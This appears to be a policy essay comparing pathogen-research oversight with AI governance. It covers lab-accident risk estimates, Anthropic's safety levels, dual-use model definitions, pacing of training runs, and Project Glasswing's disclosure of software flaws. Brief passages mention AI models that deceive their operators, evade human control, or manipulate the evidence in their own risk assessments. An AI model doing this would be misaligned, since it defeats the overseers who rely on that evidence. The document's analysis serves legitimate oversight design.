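Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiply the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads out of control. American laboratories registered to hold dangerous agents had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory each year. Simple models of flu put the chance of uncontrolled spread from one infected worker at 5% to 60%. So the yearly chance that a laboratory working with a new, transmissible flu virus starts a pandemic is between

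0.2% × 5% = 0.01% and 0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

They assume that such a pandemic would infect 24–38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1–60% of those infected. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrects the resulting death toll to about 20 million to 1.6 billion. Multiplying the deaths by the probabilities gives an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work.

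In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier uses the same American reports to estimate that his own laboratory in Rotterdam would cause an infection that spreads to others less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks that difference into eight steps and includes the objections from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

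| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people have access to his laboratory, compared with an average of 34 in the American data | 3.4 | People with access spend very different amounts of time there |
| None of the four infections involved a virus, so he counts fewer than one | 4 | Zero cases in 2,044 laboratory-years could still mean a rate of up to 0.15% |
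| His laboratory has airtight cabinets and well-trained staff who handle animals in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Staff are vaccinated | 2.9 | Many workers in the American data were too, so he counts this twice |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | He counts this twice as well, and the drugs may not work on an altered virus |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic |
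| Exposed workers go into quarantine | 100 | He has no data for this number, and quarantine fails if nobody notices the infection |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets rather than people | 2 | The experiments were meant to show what could spread between people |

Reduced shedding and quarantine alone account for a factor of 10,000, and neither number comes from a record of infected laboratory workers. Fouchier also multiplies the factors as if each safeguard worked independently. But drugs and quarantine help only if someone notices the exposure. Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015), cites an estimate that 5–15% of laboratory escapes would go undetected. If 10% do, then all the measures that depend on detection can together reduce the risk at most tenfold, however well they work. Fouchier's factors for drugs, shedding and quarantine multiply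 to 50,000. (Vaccination could reduce shedding even in unnoticed cases, but Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess is only by about 40%.)

Fouchier is right that a carefully run laboratory can be much safer than the average one. Lipsitch and Inglesby admit that their figures may be too high for this reason, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. They also give reasons why the figures may be too low, including weaker safety standards in some other countries.

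We can accept Fouchier's smaller staff and tenfold safer laboratory, use 0.15% as the rate of viral infection, and assume that one in ten infections goes unnoticed and that treatment and quarantine work perfectly for the rest. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate then falls about 450-fold, to between one in 4.5 million and one in 450,000 a year. With their death tolls, one laboratory would still cause an expected 4 to 3,600 deaths a year.

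The estimate from the study that officials commissioned during the funding pause also fell between the two. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports it as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident anywhere in American research of this kind would start a pandemic, a fiftyfold range within one careful study.

The benefits are just as uncertain, and they depend partly on the same assumptions. If ferret-adapted viruses are less dangerous to people, they are also less useful for predicting which wild viruses could cause a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that Fouchier once described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Fouchier replies that scientists can still learn from ferret experiments how viruses spread through the air. This is a reasonable defence of the research as basic science, but a weaker justification than preventing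 the next pandemic.

Reviewers can therefore follow a rule that allows research whose benefits outweigh its risks and still reach very different decisions. Those who trust Fouchier's estimate could approve almost anything useful, while those who trust Lipsitch and Inglesby's could approve hardly any of this work. A government could narrow the disagreement by choosing the accident data and the method in advance, and by requiring laboratories to provide evidence for every safety factor they claim. It should also choose assessors with no stake in the result, which excludes both the scientists who do the experiments and the people campaigning to stop them.

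Rozell doubts that any risk–benefit analysis will produce agreement, and would rather have scientists design their experiments to remove the hazard. Reviewers don't need to know the absolute risk to see that studying a harmless strain is safer than studying a deadly one. Kawaoka has agreed that some of the research could use safer methods. But the government's panel concluded that for two of the four projects it reviewed, there was no feasible, less risky way to answer the same question. Lipsitch and Inglesby would then ask whether the money would do more good if spent on a different question, such as how to make better vaccines. This test is sensible, but it requires reviewers to compare the benefits of very different kinds of research.

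### What the funding pause changed

The pause of 2014–2017 held up the 11 projects that NIH didn't exempt. At least two of them, both on bird flu, got permission to continue in 2018, after a delay of more than three years and with extra reporting requirements. The pause gave the government time to write the 2017 framework, but it didn't bring the two sides closer together.

How much danger the pause avoided depends on whose risk estimate we use. Suppose each of the 11 projects would have involved one laboratory doing transmissible flu research for three years, or 33 laboratory-years in total. The pause then avoided a 0.3–3% chance of a pandemic by Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, or about a one-in-a-billion chance by Fouchier's. Even at the highest figure, there was a 97% chance that no pandemic would have happened without the pause, so the fact that no laboratory started a flu pandemic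 in those years is almost no evidence that the pause worked.

### Why success is hard to see

Waiting longer wouldn't help much. Observers would need about 3,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic to be 95% confident that the yearly risk of causing one is below 0.1% per laboratory, and 30,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.01%. The American infection data cover seven years and only 2,044 laboratory-years, most of which didn't involve this kind of research.

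Failures can also be hard to recognise, because scientists can't always distinguish an altered virus from a natural one. None of the sources GAO reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that definitely resulted from gain-of-function research of concern. But one of its eight experts believed that such research had caused the Covid pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another thought a laboratory accident was possible.

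Fouchier writes that nobody has recorded a release in more than a century of flu research. A possible exception is the strain that spread in 1977. It was nearly identical to one from the 1950s, so many scientists think human activity reintroduced it. Fouchier replies that nobody knows what happened, and that laboratories then had little containment.

Accidents should be a better measure of safety than pandemics because they are more common, but many probably go unreported. David Manheim and Gregory Lewis counted 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidents, in which people were exposed to or infected by highly infectious pathogens. That is fewer than two a year, and American laboratories alone reported infections with listed agents at nearly the same rate, with 11 between 2004 and 2010. The definitions differ, but the comparison suggests that the count of 71 is far too low,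 and the worst-run laboratories are probably the least likely to report anything.

The number of reported accidents is also a bad target. If it rises, laboratories may be having more accidents or reporting more of them. A regulator that punished every report would encourage laboratories to hide accidents. Regular blood tests of staff would give a better measure, because they can reveal infections that nobody noticed or reported. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that many high-containment laboratories don't routinely test their staff this way.

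Missed referrals are easier to measure than avoided pandemics. Outside experts could re-examine a random sample of the proposals that funders never sent for special review and count how many needed it. The audits allowed under the 2026 policy could do this, and an audit of older proposals could show whether four projects in seven years was a reasonable number.

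## Applying biology's review system to AI

The best reason to copy biology is that its reviewers can stop a dangerous experiment before it begins, whereas AI companies do most of their testing on models they have already built. A rule that paces AI has to act before or during training, and biologists have long judged research by what it might produce. They have also spent decades arguing about which results are dangerous enough to control, and AI regulators can learn from both their conclusions and their mistakes.

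People working on AI have borrowed from biology several times since 2023. They have mostly kept the general idea and changed the details.

### AI safety levels

Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms follow biosafety levels, numbered 1 to 4, with stricter containment at each level. In September 2023 Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels loosely on them. Level 1 was for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that weren't yet reliable enough to help an attacker much, and Anthropic put its own best model, Claude 2, at this level. A model would need level 3 protections if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

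Anthropic kept the principle that containment should match the hazard. A biosafety committee usually chooses a level for an organism that already exists, but Anthropic had to write rules for models that nobody had built. It compared this to "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define the tests for level 4 before it trained any level 3 model.

The company has since given up much of this scheme. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July uses the levels only to describe safeguards on existing models. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and now thinks developers should argue that their chosen safeguards are good enough. That makes sense if nobody knows what the next model will need, but it loses much of what makes biosafety levels easy to enforce. An inspector can quickly check whether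 a laboratory has the right doors and ventilation, whereas two experts can disagree about the same safety argument.

### The "dual-use foundation model"

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 called such a model "dual-use" if it had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and was good at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to become good at them. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in *Lineage Entries*, reproduce the definition, which gives three examples of such tasks:

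1. Making it much easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Automatically finding and exploiting security flaws in a wide range of targets.
3. Evading human control through deception.

Like biology's review system, the order dealt with things that can both help and harm, but it applied to finished models rather than experiments. It also went beyond misuse to cover models that deceive their operators, which are dangerous even if everyone who uses them means well. "Dual-use" is an odd name for that danger, but the order was right to include it.

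President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A later order that month, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, directed officials to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under the revoked one that conflicted with the new policy. In June 2026 Trump created a different category, the "covered frontier model". Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that models qualify based on their hacking ability, and that officials had until 1 August to write the exact definition. Developers can voluntarily let the government examine such a model for 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The new category is narrower than the old one because a model that could help make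 a biological weapon or escape human control doesn't qualify on those grounds.

The European Union regulates "general-purpose" AI models. Its definition leaves out models that a company uses for research before putting them on the market, so it is a poor basis for pacing, where internal use matters most.

### Narrow biological models

Biology's rules fit best when the AI model is a tool for biology. Some models learn from genetic sequences or the structures of proteins and can then design new ones. Their abilities are much narrower than a chatbot's, and the main danger is that someone will misuse them to make a pathogen. Many of the developers are academic laboratories, so conditions on public grants would affect them.

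In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues use biology's categories of risky research to decide what evaluators should test for. For each category, they describe an AI ability that might serve the same purpose as that research, such as designing virus variants that evade immunity. They would start with abilities that could lead to pandemics in people, animals or plants, because an infection that spreads can do far more damage than a poison that doesn't.

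They left out lists of pathogens because a model might design something that isn't on them. They also want developers to decide in advance what result would be unacceptable and how they would respond, such as by removing data or restricting access.

Testing these models is difficult because scientists currently have to make a virus to find out whether a model's design for it works, a problem that doesn't arise with most chatbots. Making the virus could cause an accident and might be illegal to fund under the 2026 pathogen policy. Evaluators therefore need harmless substitutes that still show whether a model can design a dangerous virus.

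Limits on computing power are a poor way to control narrow models. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp et al., 2023) gives the example of RoseTTAFold, which predicts protein structures. Its developers trained it in four weeks on eight Nvidia V100 chips, at a cost of about $10,000. Even at top speed, those chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations in that time, about a fortieth of the 10²³ at which the 2023 order required developers to report a biological model. Many small groups around the world can afford to train such models, and they usually publish them for anyone to download and modify.

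Moulange and colleagues suggest reviewing the laboratory experiments that produce training data. This is a natural extension of the existing system, because universities already have committees that review such experiments. But the 2026 policy exempts most purely computational work, so American reviewers have little authority over the models trained on this data, even though they are better qualified to judge these than other AI models.

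### Grading access to pathogen data

If a developer can't train a dangerous biological model without certain data, controlling the data may be easier than controlling the model. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

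| Level | What a model might learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of use and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect new species or avoid detection | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approved uses only, in a secure computing environment |
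| 4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Users screened in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

Most biological data would be at level 0. At the highest levels, scientists would run their software where the data is stored instead of downloading the data, and officials would check the results before they could be taken out. The levels are named after biosafety levels, but level 3 data doesn't have to come from a level 3 laboratory.

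The proposal draws more on biology's failures. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little to local judgement and cover everyone, not just people with government grants. They also want a neutral body to enforce the rules, and guaranteed deadlines with a right of appeal. They would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, which avoids the problem officials had with listing the Covid virus.

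One of these lessons is hard to apply. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise dual-use rules for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", then use the same phrase to define their own levels. They propose that a new Pathogen Data Board replace the phrase with objective rules, such as which virus families and how much data each level covers. Nobody has written these rules yet, and whether the proposal is clearer than existing policy depends on them.

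There is good but early evidence that a biological model's abilities depend on its training data. The developers of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out data on some viruses, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting which variants of the Covid virus would escape immunity. So one developer's decision to leave out data isn't enough, because someone else can train the model on that data later.

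The proposal covers only newly created data, so anyone can still train a model on sequences that are already public. The restrictions would do more to control future experiments that measure the effects of particular mutations. Bloomfield and colleagues think the results of those experiments, which require skill and money, are especially useful for training dangerous models. They would have to revise the proposal's levels if models could learn the same things from sequences alone, and some models already use only sequences to predict how well a virus will do.

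### Reviewing AI research projects

Other proposals would review AI research itself. *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (Brenneis, 2025) argues that AI is so hard to govern that researchers should think about misuse early, using checklists, pre-registration (recording the plan before starting work) and ethics committees. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and Giubilini, 2026) examines how to revise existing review structures for AI. These measures could catch risks that researchers hadn't considered, such as the one at the drug company whose software designed toxic molecules.

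But biology's experience is a warning for AI. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026), which counts AI among the fields that produce such research, describes oversight as layers of imperfect checks by researchers, universities, funders, journals and governments, each of which can catch what the others miss. The article argues that few of these groups do their part consistently. For example, few researchers have training in dual-use issues, and few universities have a suitable committee.

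The layers are also less independent in frontier AI. A single company employs the researchers, pays for the work, assesses the danger and decides what to publish. An ethics committee inside that company could still ask useful questions, but it would answer to the same executives as everyone else. A university committee would be more independent, but it would see little of this work, because few organisations outside the largest companies can afford to train a frontier model.

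### A frontier training run, step by step

Suppose an American company wants to begin a 120-day training run in January. It expects the new model to be better than the last one at programming, science and AI research, but doesn't know by how much. The table compares what an American biologist must do under the 2026 policy with the closest equivalent in AI.

| Step | In biology | Nearest counterpart in AI | Does it work? |
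|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The scientist says in advance whether the work could have a listed effect | The company compares its model with capability thresholds | Partly, but mostly once there is a model to test |
| Risk–benefit assessment | The scientist and a university committee write one before she applies | Anthropic's risk reports | Partly, because the company judges itself, usually after training |
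| Mitigation plan | The plan must keep the experiment from becoming the banned kind | Filters, access controls, security and monitoring | Fairly well for misuse, less well for misalignment |
| Higher review | An independent body advises the funder, normally within 90 days | Voluntary government testing before release | No, because nobody has to approve the run |
| Continuing reports | Yearly checks, and a duty to stop and report dangerous surprises | Risk reports and evaluators inside some companies | The reporting works, but there is no duty to stop |

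### Scope

The usual objection to the first step is that nobody can list a general model's abilities in advance. A biologist who plans to alter a flu virus at least knows which pathogen she is working with. In 2023 Anthropic compared the unpredictability of AI models to a car industry in which any new car might suddenly develop a dangerous power, such as firing a rocket booster.

Biology's rules provide a partial answer. American policy now lists harmful effects instead of particular pathogens, and an AI regulator could similarly list the harms it wants to prevent without predicting every skill that might lead to them. It could ask whether a new model might help a novice make a biological weapon, attack many computer systems at once, escape human control, or greatly speed up AI research. The company in the example would have to answer "possibly" to all four questions.

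That answer would put every frontier training run in scope. Scope that broad would be a serious problem in biology, where officials have thousands of projects to sort, but it matters much less in AI because only a few companies train frontier models. A regulator could review every run without debating which ones deserve it.

The regulator would still need to know when a model had become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic found its own thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic adopted the stronger safeguards anyway. A regulator could require them whenever a company can't prove that its model is below the threshold.

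The company should repeat this step during training because surprising abilities may appear as a model's predictions improve. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. A new model that ends with ten times its predecessor's effective compute would reach only one such checkpoint before the end of the run. A regulator that wanted to catch surprises early would need more frequent checks.

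### Risk and benefit

Anthropic must explain in its risk reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks, much as American reviewers of pathogen research had to under the 2017 framework. But the reports cover models that already exist, so the company in the example could begin its training run without writing one. The chief executive and another senior employee make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust that helps oversee Anthropic must also approve. These are real checks, but everyone involved has a duty to the company, whereas biology's new review body is meant to be independent.

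A general model also has so many possible benefits that its developer could justify almost any risk. If the model might help cure cancer, a small chance of catastrophe can seem acceptable. The reviewers should therefore compare the planned run with a safer alternative, such as the same run six months later with better monitoring. They would then count as a benefit only what people would lose by waiting. Biology's reviewers make a similar comparison when they ask whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

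### Mitigation

AI companies have more practice with this step than with any other. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. These measures leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and control who can use it. A biologist's plan has to prevent the dangerous result itself. AI developers can come closest to this by leaving hazardous data out of training. That works better for a narrow biological model than for a general one, since a model that is good at fixing software will probably also be good at finding flaws to exploit.

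Leaving the ability in place is riskier because models can be copied. Someone who steals the weights can remove the filters and run as many copies as the available chips allow. Pathogens reproduce too, but a thief has to get them out of a laboratory and keep them alive. Reviewers could require better security before training starts, but Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If the company in the example expects its model to attract that kind of attack, a plan that depends on keeping the weights secret isn't adequate yet.

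A scientist cannot withdraw a dangerous method after publishing it, but an AI company can withdraw a model if it has kept the weights secure and runs the model only on its own computers. Publishing the weights removes this option, so reviewers should treat it as a separate and much more serious decision.

Another objection is that dual-use review is about people who misuse research, while a misaligned model could cause harm by itself. This is only partly right, because biosafety has always dealt with accidents too. Laboratories isolate viruses so they don't escape, and the company can similarly isolate its model and limit what it can reach.

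The comparison fails when the hazard can interfere with the safety work, and biology has no rule to copy for that case. A virus can't recognise an inspection or alter the laboratory's records. Anthropic warns in its July policy that AI may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be capable of manipulating the evidence. The mitigation plan for the training run should therefore specify which evidence comes from people or systems the model can't influence.

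### Higher review

The biologist needs her funder's approval because the funder pays for the work. The company in the example pays for its own training run, so it can go ahead even if a reviewer objects. The government's 30-day examination is voluntary, concentrates on hacking, and happens only after the company has built the model. Anthropic also asks outside experts to review some of its risk reports, but they can only criticise a report and can't stop anything. Its policy requires an outside review only when the trust that helps oversee the company requests one, or when a model crosses the company's threshold for automated research and the public report omits important information.

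Canada's licensing law shows that biological oversight doesn't have to depend on grants. Congress could require a licence for frontier training, and Anthropic states in its own policy that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Until there is a law, the government could set conditions as a customer. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president asked officials to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, and the contracts for those models could require a review of each new training run. This would be much weaker than a licence, because a company could avoid the review by giving up the contract.

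Critics could also reasonably conclude that a review of AI modeled on biology's would always be out of date. Biology's review body has 90 days to respond, and its rules can take years to change. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out how much AI helps people with biological work, but says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

A review is out of date only if the company can move on to the next generation before the review ends. If the company had to wait 90 days for approval before each 120-day run, it would complete about 1.7 generations a year instead of three. This would slow AI development enough for reviewers to keep up, which is the purpose of pacing. Opponents of pacing would see this as a reason to reject the review, but they would be objecting to the delay, not to the reviewers' ability to do their job.

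Slow changes to the rules are a more serious problem. The American government took over 14 months to replace its last pathogen policy, and the company could train three models in that time. A law should therefore specify who reviews training runs and what powers the reviewers have, and let an agency update the tests and thresholds.

### After approval

Regular reporting is better in AI than in biology. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, while a biologist's university has to check her work only once a year. GovAI notes that these reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, but evaluators inside the company can now check some of it.

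The difference is greater when something goes wrong. A biologist whose experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and tell the authorities within 24 hours. If Anthropic decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can keep using the model in the meantime. A licence for the training run could easily include the same rule that biologists follow.

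A model can also become more capable after the review, without further training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this happens. Users can let a model compute for longer, connect it to better tools, or combine it with something its developer never had, such as secret government data. In one experiment, researchers found a better way to use extra computing time, which let a small Qwen model perform as well as larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. Google's Big Sleep, a language model given a security researcher's tools, found a previously unknown security flaw.

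The biologist must ask her funder before changing her approved mitigation plan, and the AI company could similarly have to ask before giving its model important new tools or far more computing time. This requirement wouldn't control what customers do with the model, so Goemans and colleagues recommend monitoring after release. They would also supplement the review of models with oversight of the companies that provide them.

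### What banking and aviation would add

Bank supervision is a better precedent than biology's review system for overseeing a whole company. Supervisors monitor a bank continuously and can demand changes before it fails, whereas biology's reviewers mostly judge one project at a time. An AI supervisor with similar powers could notice that a company had moved staff away from safety work or was using a new model to speed up its research, even if no training run was awaiting approval.

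Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, and a manufacturer needs further approval for major changes. They can also ground every aircraft of one type after an accident while independent investigators look for the cause. An AI regulator with the same power could suspend every copy of a model that had attacked another company, unless its developer had published the weights.

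## Pairing hazardous advances with protective work

A regulator that can refuse or suspend a model needs a test for when to do so. Pairing is a narrow test. It holds back a hazardous advance only until the matching protection is ready, so someone could support it and still think that AI as a whole is moving too slowly.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The idea goes back to 2002, when Bostrom argued for "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*. He thought that people would nearly always find ways around bans on commercially valuable technologies, and that with some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But governments and funders can influence which technologies are developed first. Bostrom wanted them to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology,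 for example, this would mean developing vaccines, drugs and sensors before weapons.

Bostrom's most extreme case was a technology for building microscopic machines that copy themselves and could destroy the biosphere. He argued that countries should restrict it until reliable defences were in place and, as a last resort, use force against a country that refused. A strict rule can require measures this extreme when one holdout is enough to cause a disaster. Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the technologies to develop early, because it could help against other dangers, so the principle doesn't automatically favour slowing AI.

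*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea for research funders and regulators, who would change the relative timing of new technologies to reduce a specific risk. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, describes three kinds of protection in *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies change the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a power station. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, reduce the harm without changing the risky technology. Substitutes, such as solar power, provide the same benefit with less risk.

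Sandberg's clearest example is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which cryptographers are trying to put in place before anyone builds one that can break today's codes. The hazard is foreseeable, and the encryption protects directly against it. He expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. If he is right, pairing works better for a particular ability of an AI model, such as finding software flaws, than for the model as a whole.

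He would also rather speed up protection than slow down hazards. A single funder can pay for a vaccine even if every other funder thinks it is a waste of money, whereas a delay works only if every developer waits.

### Three strengths of pairing

Pairing applies this thinking to one advance at a time. Suppose an advance would multiply the number of successful attacks by *k*, and a countermeasure stops a share *e* of them. Successful attacks don't increase if *k*(1 − *e*) ≤ 1, so the countermeasure must stop a share of at least 1 − 1/*k*. That share is two thirds if the advance triples successful attacks and 90% if it multiplies them by ten. A second tenfold advance raises the requirement to 99%, so protection that was good enough for one model may be far too weak for the next.

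People could mean any of three rules by pairing:

| Rule | What the developer must do | What happens if the protection is late |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional spending | Spend a set share of its resources on protection | The advance goes ahead |
| Parallel development | Start work on the protection when it starts on the advance | The advance goes ahead |
| Protection first | Show that the protection works before going further | The advance waits |

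Requiring the protective work to come first is the only form of pairing that limits the pace of hazardous advances. It also gives the developer a strong incentive to finish the countermeasure quickly, because its own product is delayed until then. A general speed limit doesn't create this incentive, since the company has to wait regardless of progress on countermeasures.

A protective measure should count as working only once people are using it. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks, adopted them slowly, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

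### Threat research in biodefence

Biologists who make a pathogen more dangerous often justify the work by the vaccines and treatments it could lead to. At most, the hazardous and protective work proceed in parallel, since even the 2026 American policy doesn't require these scientists to deliver a countermeasure.

No reliable figure exists for how often such research has led to a countermeasure, and the experts GAO interviewed were evenly split on whether it had helped at all. A funder could collect better evidence cheaply by having each applicant name the countermeasure they expect, then checking five or ten years later whether anyone made it. Until funders do this, reviewers should give little weight to a general promise of future vaccines.

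Sandberg would pair risky pathogen research with work on universal vaccines, which protect against a whole class of pathogens. Requiring the vaccine first would often be difficult, because its developers might need the altered virus to test it. Software has the same problem, since nobody can patch a flaw before someone finds it. A solution is to let a few people create or find the hazard under tight control, and to give others access only once a vaccine or patch exists.

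### Telling the defenders first

Software security already works roughly like this. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write a patch, and the finder publishes the details later. By convention, the finder waits 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. The details come out after 90 days even if there is no patch, so this is parallel development with a deadline. The deadline stops a company from ignoring a report forever, but it can also leave users exposed if the maintainers are slow.

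*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposes a similar system for AI. A developer or outside researcher who finds that a model has a dangerous ability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies responsible for particular risks, before the public heard about them. In one scenario, a company finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government uses the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In another, a free tool for designing biological molecules becomes better at designing pathogens, and officials track its progress while developing countermeasures.

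This would give defenders a head start, which would help a lot if they can use it. But dangerous abilities, unlike software flaws, often have no maintainer who can fix them. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that no agency is clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act on their own. Their reporting system also does not hold a model back until defenders have finished their work. The proposal built on reporting duties in President Biden's now-revoked executive order, and it covers only American companies and agencies.

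### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing comes closer to putting protection first. At its launch in April 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from the public and gave it to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws in it before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, explains that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that Anthropic would release models of this class once it had those safeguards. Anthropic didn't promise to wait until the partners had patched their software.

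In August the company widened access to the next version, Mythos 5, but kept some of the protection. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), business customers can have the model scan their code, but they get its findings instead of direct access.

Anthropic itself also scans open-source software. Six outside security firms check some of the findings before anyone reports them to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The results are the best evidence available on what happens when AI speeds up the discovery of flaws but people still have to fix them.

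Critics and Anthropic count Glasswing's fixes differently. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws. Anthropic's dashboard for the same day (2026) lists 629 patched flaws, or about 12%. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) explains that the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. He also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

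| | VulnCheck's count from the ledger | Anthropic's dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by 2 November | 5,083 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by 2 November | 217 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 4% | 12% |
| Earlier share | 9% in September | 6% in May |

The dashboard is probably the better guide to how many flaws maintainers have fixed. Anthropic had sent more than half of the reports since VulnCheck's September review, and many were still within the 90-day window, so neither count gives a final success rate.

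The backlog of unpatched flaws grew quickly. A copy of the May dashboard on the security website Openwall (2026) shows 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported 3,491 more and maintainers patched another 532, or about one for every six and a half new reports. The number of unpatched flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

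That calculation counts every report as needing a patch, but many don't. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside checking. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Six more were real but minor, and he hadn't yet decided on the rest. Claude also overrates severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws both Claude and maintainers had assessed by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The backlog therefore contains far fewer than 4,458 dangerous flaws, but maintainers have to read the reports to find them.

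Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, in effect asking for pacing, because people can't write patches as fast as a model can find flaws.

Companies that fix their own code have kept up much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. The lag in open-source software therefore seems to come mostly from a shortage of people to check reports and write patches, which money could reduce. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, though The Next Web describes it as credits. If those are credits for using Claude, they won't directly pay volunteers for their time.

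Finding software flaws also creates a hazard. Anthropic's list held 37,966 possible flaws in November, and the company says a lack of capacity has kept it from reporting many that it knows are real. Anyone who stole the list could use it to find flaws in unpatched software without needing the model.

VulnCheck reports that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if private disclosure worked and most users patched in time.

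Outsiders can check some of this. Before Anthropic publishes a flaw, it publishes a fingerprint, a string of characters computed from the flaw's details, so that anyone can later confirm that the details match. The security expert Schneier (2026) had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking people to trust it. Fingerprints only partly address this complaint because they can't show that a secret flaw is real or serious. But a regulator could use the same method to establish when a developer knew about a hazard without revealing the hazard to attackers.

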